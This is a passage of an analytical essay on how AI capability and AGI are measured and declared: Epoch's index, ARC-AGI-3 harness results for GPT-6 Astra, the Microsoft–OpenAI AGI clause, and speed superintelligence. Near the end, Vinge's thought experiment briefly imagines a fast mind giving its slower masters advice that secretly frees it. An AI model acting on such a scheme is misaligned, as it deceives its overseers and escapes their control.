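| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Newer models have already passed Astra. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi gives scores of 173.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 169.8 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. He adds in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable. The top models now lead GPT-5 by about 23 points, nearly as much as GPT-5 led GPT-4. GPT-5.2 ranked second of 151 models when it came out, and Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2* now ranks it joint 44th of 242.

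An index value corresponds to an expected score on each benchmark, which gives it meaning. GPT-5 mini at medium effort, for example, has an index of 142, and Epoch AI lists its scores as 78% on a mock version of an American school mathematics contest and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for models that do not reason at length. In another analysis, Epoch AI finds that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024.

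Such comparisons of speed assume that ten points are worth the same anywhere on the scale. Epoch says they are, in theory. *General capability*, a forum post about how people graph AI progress, objects that the distances between scores depend on the modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ. The objection is right, because someone could stretch the top half of the scale, bend every curve to match, and predict exactly the same test results. The models would stay in the same order, but progress would look faster. The acceleration has some outside support, because the length of task AI can complete, as measured by METR, also began growing faster in 2024, though only 40% faster.

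### The general factor in people and in language models

Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one of classics, French, English and mathematics tended to do well in the others, and he proposed that one general ability contributed to all of them. Later researchers found positive correlations between almost any two mental tests. In a varied set of tests, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences between people's scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities and chance.

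A general factor describes differences between people and is not a part of anyone's brain. Psychologists agree that it appears in the data but have never agreed on its cause.

Several groups have looked for a general factor in language models. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge and reading. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the same scores can often support either one broad factor or several correlated narrow ones. Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models scored higher on the general factor, but they left open whether it reflected intelligence or just acquired knowledge. According to Ho and colleagues'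 summary, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a handful of dimensions explained much of the variation in language models' scores, and that models scored steadily higher on those dimensions with more training compute, the amount of calculation used in training.

Epoch's own search used principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component accounts for about half the variation, much like the general factor in people. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the tests.

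That figure needs some caution because Epoch estimated the many missing scores, each from the five most similar models. This assumes that models that score similarly on some tests also do so on others, so it probably makes the scores look more orderly than they are.

### Claudiness

The next component was barely larger than one would expect from random data, but it had an obvious interpretation. It gave high weights to tests of simulated office work, using a computer, and running a factory in the game Factorio, and negative weights to understanding videos, predicting where objects in a picture will go, and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called it "Claudiness".

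Ho and colleagues found something similar in the index's prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding. However, these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a laboratory can change its priorities.

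Two models with similar index values can therefore have very different abilities. GPT-5.2 has an index of 155, and Claude Opus 4.5, released about two weeks earlier, has 152. The best models gain three points in roughly 11 weeks. Yet Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 48% of a set of chess puzzles and Opus 4.5 solved 14%. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, the scores were 32% and 5%. Epoch's separate mathematics index is a better guide for choosing a model for that subject.

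### Why the scores might rise together

Scores can correlate without reflecting a common ability. If we measured the height and vocabulary of children aged 4 to 16, the two would correlate strongly, because older children are taller and know more words. We wouldn't infer a general factor of height and vocabulary from this. Psychologists avoid the problem by comparing people of the same age.

AI models differ from one another much more than children of the same age do. A model from 2026 has usually had far more training than one from 2023, with better methods and data, so it does better at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that, for this reason, scores on different tests will correlate more strongly when the models come from many years.

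Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of training compute by comparing models built in the same way. In three families of Meta's Llama models, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 units, roughly 70% of the 0.55 units they estimate the frontier gains in a year. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 12 models, but it shows how a single input could raise every score at once. A fairer test of a general factor would compare models released at about the same time with similar amounts of training. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 at chess suggests that scores on different tests would agree less in that comparison.

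Scores can also correlate without any common input. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear when no general ability exists. Suppose the mind has thousands of tiny independent skills, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will share about half their skills by chance, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With n tests and the same correlation r between every pair, the largest component accounts for (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n of the variation. For ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, that is 55%, close to what Epoch found. In a language model, the tiny skills might be facts and routines picked up from the training data.

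Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier. Suppose reading settles at its own starting level plus half the level of vocabulary, and vocabulary settles at its own starting level plus half the level of reading. If the starting levels are unrelated and vary equally, the final levels have a correlation of 0.8, because each now includes a large share of the other's starting level. Something like this could happen in AI if, for example, learning to program also helps a model reason about other things.

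Models' benchmark scores may also rise together for a commercial reason that has no equivalent in people. Epoch contrasts two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

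Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's effort on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is better evidence, because a company would have less reason to pay for practice tasks in both accounting and law if one ability governed everything. However, early language models beat specialised programs at many language tasks after learning only to predict the next word, as one would expect in the deep world. Our world is probably a mixture of the two, and the more contingent it is, the less one can infer from a high index about tasks that nobody has trained models for.

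One could test this by giving models an unusual task and checking whether the index predicts their scores. But people outside the companies do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual.

### What the index cannot detect

A correlation can only reveal abilities in which models differ. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores cannot correlate with anything and show only that the test is hard. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so a test of that ability would not have separated them. The index can therefore rise by 20 points while a weakness that all the models share does not change.

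Epoch AI also has to use existing tests. It looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy, and each must give a score between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues think their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and point out that benchmarks are far from covering all useful work. A month-long project is expensive to set up and hard to mark, so few people turn one into a benchmark. *General capability* adds that people design benchmarks with current models in mind. They tend to choose tasks just beyond what models can do, which are also the tasks developers are about to work on.

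Developers might also train for particular tests. To check, Ho and colleagues fitted the index separately to benchmarks that laboratories report in their own announcements and to benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, but random splits often gave a similar gap. This is mildly reassuring, although it can't rule out training that raises scores on both kinds.

### Where AGI would be on the scale

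Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the index has no threshold for AGI. Two analysts with the same scores and Epoch's public code would agree on which models had reached 160, but they would find no reason in the data to count 160 as AGI and not 150. The best scores have climbed steadily, with no gap that might mark a natural threshold.

The trend in the index depends little on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the yearly gain mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units. The scores of single models are less certain. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could say with confidence whether it had passed a threshold of 155. The weights also depend partly on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If somebody split one benchmark into two similar halves, the same questions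 would count about twice as much.

The index accounts for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, in human working time. The median for a single benchmark is 62%. This suggests that a combined score captures more than most single tests do. But time horizons also come from tests, mostly of software tasks, so this does not show that the index predicts how useful a model is at work.

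The largest obstacle to using the index for AGI is that it includes no humans. Epoch could give people the same tests, but their results would not fit the curves. Most adults can solve simple visual puzzles but not graduate-level chemistry questions, while many models have done better on the chemistry. A single scale has to rank one of these tests as harder, so it cannot fit both the adults' scores and the models'. An average adult would be far above those models on a scale built from puzzles and far below them on one built from chemistry, so when AI passed "human level" would depend on which tests Epoch had included.

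## GPT-6 Astra and the question of who decides that AGI has arrived

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that designs puzzles for testing AI, gave people and AI systems the same unfamiliar games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. When OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

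### Games without instructions

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how well it performs particular tasks. A program can become superhuman at Go through millions of practice games and still be unable to learn anything else. ARC Prize therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

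The foundation describes its latest test of this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might try each key, notice that one moves a block, and eventually work out where the block has to go. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions like green for "go", so players need to understand only basic ideas, such as the fact that objects persist and can collide.

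Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. For each level a system finishes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h/a)²

A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. ARC Prize caps h/a at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut cannot distort the total. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1/15 for the first to 5/15 for the last. A system that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%. It would get the same score if it finished all five levels but took about 58% more actions than the baseline on each, so a middling score doesn't show whether a system failed to finish some levels or used too many actions.

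ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but many individual testers may have failed. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for inclusion if at least two of them finished. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%. A system that scores 100% therefore does as well as a typical person who succeeds, which is much better than the average tester.

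### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 games that it keeps private. The scores rose very quickly in 2026.

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March–April | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The standard harness is minimal so that every company's model plays under the same conditions. The model can keep any notes it writes, but the harness discards the private reasoning behind each move. As OpenAI explained in July, the harness also drops the oldest part of the record once the record exceeds 175,000 characters.

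The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its maker's methods of managing memory. Astra could keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarised the record when it grew too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction. When OpenAI tried both settings on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public demonstration games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

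ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

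The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, with its memory intact and its reasoning switched off, beat its best score on the standard harness by 34 points. Oddly, on the standard harness Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model without private reasoning writes more of its reasoning into its notes, which the standard harness keeps. That would fit OpenAI's view that forgetting was the main difficulty.

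Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which had made the comparison itself, explains that the two models used different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions another discrepancy, between OpenAI's draft for journalists, which gave 98.6%, and the published page, which gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both numbers, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI probably just switched to the better run. The change hardly matters here, but picking the best of several runs could determine whether a system close to a pass mark passes.

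### The model, or the model with its software

At launch, ARC Prize kept scores from specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard, because such scores partly measure the intelligence of whoever built the harness. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with the Duke harness. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

This objection has little force against the Provider Adapter. Its two settings contain no advice about the games, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. The human testers could also remember why they had made their last move. Discarding a model's reasoning on every turn is a bit like wiping a chess player's memory after each move, except for what she has written down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to win with notes alone, and perhaps it should, but ARC Prize did not require this of its human testers.

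Every score measures a model together with some software, since a model needs software even to press a key. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a paper about such software, treats a change in a game's description or available actions as creating a different environment, and keeps these fixed when comparing agents. By that rule, 62.7% is the score to compare with that of another company's model. But a claim that AGI exists is about what a working system can do, so 99.9% is more relevant, as long as the claim is about Astra together with its memory software. Neither harness changes Astra's weights, so neither score is evidence about long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

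It is also unclear what "as efficiently as a human" should cover. ARC Prize counts only actions, partly because this penalises blind trial and error. It does not count the thinking a system does between moves. By this measure, Astra learned the games more efficiently than people did when run with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

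The answer is the opposite when the resource is money. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed, so the people were roughly 20 times cheaper. Another resource is the amount of text a system has to read. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first.

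### What Astra did less well

Astra solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists that result alongside several lower scores that OpenAI reported.

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 59.3% |
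| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming and running computers by typed command | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Business processes that involve several applications | 41.4% |

These percentages don't show how Astra compares with people. Comparisons with Sol are more informative. According to Live Science, Artificial Analysis gave the two models the same overall score. Astra set a record on Epoch's index, but it scored lower than Sol on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations and did worse at customer service, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. A model can evidently become far better at learning unfamiliar games without becoming better at office work.

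### Who says that AGI is here

Brockman left users to decide whether Astra was AGI, but Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It had warned at the start that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Its president, Greg Kamradt, still praised Astra in OpenAI's announcement for "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The two positions are consistent, because ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire and the benchmark covers one kind of game. A benchmark of this sort can therefore rule out AGI, by including something that people learn easily and the system doesn't, but it can never confirm it. ARC Prize plans harder tests, and AGI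 would arrive when nobody could devise another test that people learn easily and the system doesn't.

Gary Marcus, who helped to write the ten-ability definition, disputed Huang's claim and pointed to a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They had said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. This rule falls between the two ways of combining criteria described in the first section, because a system may fail two tasks but cannot make up for a third failure by doing exceptionally well on the others.

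Other researchers disagree with Brockman about the date. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, one of the two people whose 2023 claim Morris and colleagues rated as Emerging, told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models. He thinks a model must learn so much about the world to predict the next word that it can then attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, though faster. He and Agüera y Arcas could disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if they both accepted all of Astra's test scores.

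### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* seven months before Astra, argued that existing systems were already generally intelligent. It reasoned that we recognise general intelligence in other people without a decisive test, by gathering increasingly demanding evidence, and that we should judge machines the same way.

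In a University of California summary of the argument, Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. A system at the lowest tier can hold an adequate conversation, one at the expert tier wins gold medals at olympiads and solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and one at the superhuman tier makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his co-authors think that leading language models have reached the expert tier, and that a stricter standard for general intelligence would exclude nearly all humans. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that people are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

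They are right that a definition of human-level intelligence should not require a machine to do what almost no human can. The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because many people now use "AGI" to mean a system that could take over most jobs, which a generally intelligent system might not be able to do.

Another objection is that the argument treats people and language models as black boxes and compares only their outputs, even though our idea of intelligence comes from people and engineers built the models to predict text. How a system came about does not settle what it can do, but it does affect what we can infer from a few good results, as in Mitchell's example of the bar exam.

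### Bolder claims in November

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The original proof was more than 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. According to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished independent technical checks by 27 November, and the main ones had succeeded. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not yet declared the problem solved.

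Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, though El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not identify the model he meant. LeCun replied that it was a strange superintelligence that still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. One response in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) was that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training. This is a fair correction because a comparison of learning speeds should include what each learner already knew. It does not establish Musk's claim, however, because a system that greatly exceeds people in mathematics could still be well behind them in other fields.

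The proof was also joint work. Human researchers still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies for November's results, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, so he evidently did not think it had already arrived.

### A contract that turned on the word

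Unlike these people, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to prove their position to a judge, because for several years large sums of money depended on whether AGI existed.

Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which was taken almost word for word from OpenAI's 2018 charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Willison explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

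The wording suits a mission statement better than a contract. "Most" work could mean most hours, most jobs or most wages. Manual work is economically valuable too, so a system that could do only desk jobs, even all of them, might not qualify. It would easily qualify under Fortune's (2025) paraphrase of the definition, which covers "cognitive tasks". The standard also shifts as machines improve, because a task is no longer worth much once a machine can do it cheaply.

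The vagueness was dangerous for Microsoft because OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft could gain if OpenAI never declared it. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, reports that some Microsoft executives had always thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but that Microsoft accepted it because it was so far behind in AI. OpenAI's executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI because of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, though such an agent would have been far from able to do most economically valuable work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called self-declared AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to Slashdot's *What is AGI?*.

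The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the reported $100 billion profit test as an addition to the charter's wording. In the report that Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems needed only "the ability to generate" the profits. Accountants can verify what a company has earned, but what it could earn is a forecast, and the two sides had good reason to make different forecasts.

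In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim that AGI had arrived. They also made less depend on the panel's verdict, by letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. A verdict that AGI had arrived would still have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and, if it came before 2030, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The payments were 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, a one-year delay in the verdict would have been worth about $10 billion to Microsoft. Independent experts have no such stake, but they would still have had to decide what "most" means in the definition of AGI.

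When money depends on a definition of AGI, both sides need to agree on the details before anyone knows the result, and to check whether the definition has been met using evidence they can both see. For a test like ARC-AGI-3, they would have to name the harness, the comparison group and the number of attempts. Neither side should be able to force a verdict by releasing a product or block one by withholding a model. It also helps if payments change gradually, so that billions of dollars don't depend on a single point on a test.

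In April 2026, the companies simplified the matter by using dates. OpenAI's payments run through 2030, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Dates are easy to verify, and neither company can bring them forward. So when Brockman talked about AGI in September, his words did not affect those payments, though a year earlier they might have started a legal battle. His words may still have had commercial value, since The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that Astra was released before a planned stock market listing.

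### Whether the test or the contract could settle it

Judges who agree on a harness will agree on an ARC-AGI-3 score, because a computer counts the actions. Even a panel of experts could not have applied the charter's definition nearly as confidently. The ARC-AGI-3 games also come closer than the profit test to measuring a single property, since they all require a player to work out unfamiliar rules.

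Astra's score differs by 37 points between harnesses, so switching harnesses could reverse the verdict at any pass mark between 63% and 99%. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort barely changes the score. The verdict also depends on which people Astra is compared with. If the standard were the average tester's 48%, Astra would probably pass on either harness, although OpenAI seems to have based that estimate on the easier public games.

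ARC Prize says scores on its earlier puzzles signalled the arrival of the reasoning models that now power coding tools. Astra's near-perfect score did not predict better office work, but it may predict something about research. In November, two physicists used Astra to develop new approaches to old problems in their field, though other scientists have not yet established whether those approaches work. Meeting the contract's threshold would certainly have had consequences, because the two companies had agreed on them in advance. Microsoft would have lost money or rights on the day of the verdict, even if OpenAI's systems were no more capable than the day before.

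## Amodei's "country of geniuses", a definition that includes speed

Most of the definitions so far pay little attention to how fast a system thinks. Legg and Hutter's universal measure ignores speed, ARC Prize counts a player's actions but not the time between them, and Hendrycks and his co-authors give speed ten points out of a hundred. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives it a much larger role. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, describes what he calls "powerful AI" and sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the description in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about risks that appeared on 26 January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It has six parts:

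1. The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
2. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or directing experiments, and does it better than the most capable people in the world.
3. It can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
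4. It has no body, but it can control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Slow equipment or software may hold it up.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with extra training for some groups of them.

Amodei based the range of 10 to 100 times human speed on the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. The range is about right. A person reading 250 words a minute needs 72 seconds for a 300-word page, so the model reads about 36 times faster. Typing the page at 40 words a minute takes seven and a half minutes, so the model writes over 20 times faster, or more if the person has to stop and think.

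He is less careful with the numbers in the second essay. There he imagines 50 million geniuses and says that AI can operate "hundreds of times faster" than people, but in the same sentence he has the country taking only ten cognitive actions for each of ours. A year's thinking would take about five weeks at 10 times human speed and 29 hours at 300 times.

### Whether speed and number belong in the definition

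Amodei's wording suggests that he doesn't count speed or number as intelligence. He uses "pure intelligence" only for the first part, and in a note to the 2024 essay he defines intelligence as a general ability to solve problems in many fields, through reasoning, learning, planning and creativity.

If a company trained such a model and then lost most of its computers in a fire, it could no longer run millions of copies, so the model would no longer fit the description. But the model's weights would be the same, and each remaining copy could prove the same theorems. The number of copies is therefore a fact about the company's hardware. Speed depends on both the hardware and the model, since larger models tend to run more slowly and some models write much more than others before they answer.

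But it makes sense for Amodei to include speed and number, because he wasn't trying to define intelligence. In 2024 he wanted a starting point for counting the next five to ten years of progress, and in 2026 he wanted to describe the level of AI that would worry a government. One genius working at an ordinary pace would not worry a government much. For both purposes, what a system can get done matters more than what it could eventually work out.

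Amodei also dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype. Schacht, a blogger, quotes him as saying that AGI is a "meaningless buzzword" if it refers to something discrete, because progress is a smooth exponential. Schacht then points out that the "country of geniuses" is one of the best descriptions he has read of an almost discrete point. I think both can be right, since a point on a smooth curve can be a useful marker even if nothing special happens there.

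However, the speed condition does little to identify that point. By Amodei's account, chatbots already read and wrote at the required speed in 2024, when they were far from meeting the first condition. Speed matters in his definition because it multiplies the effect of a system's other abilities.

### The fast dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) separated speed from other kinds of superiority. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that over some years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set him free.

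Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be more than a human-level mind running faster, though he found it hard to say what. He imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously, and doubted that "a thousand years of doggy living" would give it any human insight. He thought the dog's mind might achieve something if somebody cleverly rewired it first, but then the achievement would be due to the rewiring.

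The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary, describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster, and a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. The summary compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

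Speed and number are easy to confuse because both increase the amount of thinking done in a day. A million copies at ten times human speed do as much thinking as ten million at human speed. But when the steps of a job depend on one another, a faster mind can finish it sooner, while adding more minds often doesn't help. The reading group's example is looking up a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a bit sooner than one.

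A large enough speedup can look like a difference in kind. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a simulated human brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times faster, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Bostrom adds that a dropped teacup would seem to fall for several hours to a mind running 10,000 times faster, though a fall of one metre would actually seem to take about 75 minutes.

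Vinge's dog shows that speed alone can't turn every mind into a human one, but it doesn't show that there is a kind of mind as far above ours as ours is above a dog's. People who believe in such minds mostly reason by extrapolation. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, not just because they are faster, and he sees no good reason to think that humans are near the top of the scale. That seems a reasonable guess, but the physicist David Deutsch argues against it.

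### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. On this view, an alien or an AI could have more memory than a person or think faster, but it could not understand anything that people could never understand. We could make up the difference in memory and speed with tools, as we already do with paper and computers.

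A machine that can carry out a certain small set of operations can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A pocket calculator that only adds is below this threshold, and a cheap laptop and a supercomputer are both above it. Deutsch thinks explanation has a similar threshold, which humans have crossed and other animals have not. So he can agree with Vinge about the dog and still deny that any mind is to us as we are to dogs.

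Bostrom had considered a version of this in 1997, when he asked in *Genius dogs* whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it were sped up enough. He noted that any person of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper could act as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A fast enough person could therefore carry out the program of any superintelligent computer by hand and get the same answers.

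Suppose a language model does 100 billion multiplications for each word it writes, which is plausible for a large one. A person doing one multiplication a second without a break would need about 3,200 years to produce a word. At a million times human speed, a word would still take 28 hours. So even if minds differed only in speed and memory, the differences could be large enough to put some ideas permanently out of our reach in practice.

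A second difficulty is that a person could do all this arithmetic without understanding the result. A laptop can also run any program, and nobody infers that it can explain anything. So even if people can compute everything, Deutsch needs a separate argument that they can understand everything. He says that if we could never understand what some other mind understands, part of the world would be inexplicable, and he compares this idea to an appeal to the supernatural. I don't think this follows. No dog can grasp the explanation of the tides, but the tides aren't supernatural. Deutsch would answer that dogs don't explain things at all, whereas we do. But nobody has shown that being able to explain some things means being able to explain everything.

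Bostrom's early writings were also cautious here. *FAQ*, a 1998 draft on superintelligence that uses the same dog example, says that only "some people" think there could be minds no human mind could match at any speed. It adds that the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence may not be clear-cut.

### A society that speeds up together

In a 2012 paper, Marcus Hutter, who devised the universal measure with Legg, imagined a simulated world whose inhabitants are programs. If somebody runs the whole simulation much faster, the inhabitants can't tell, because their clocks, conversations and experiments all speed up together. If they have a window onto our world, we look "slower (but not dumber)" to them. When we look at their world, we might see only a blur of activity.

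Hutter concludes that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. He gets a different result when only the agent or only its surroundings speed up. An agent that speeds up while its surroundings stay the same has more time to think about each observation, so it should make better decisions. But it gets less new information per hour of its own thinking, and there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with a given amount of information. If the surroundings speed up instead, the agent has more information for each decision and less time to consider it.

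Amodei's country is in the first position, because it shares the world with people, bacteria, courts and delivery vans, none of which speed up with it. We can therefore learn little from Hutter's isolated society about what the country could do to the rest of the world. But Hutter's example does show that the country's advantage depends on its speed relative to its surroundings, and that its citizens might not feel any cleverer than we do.

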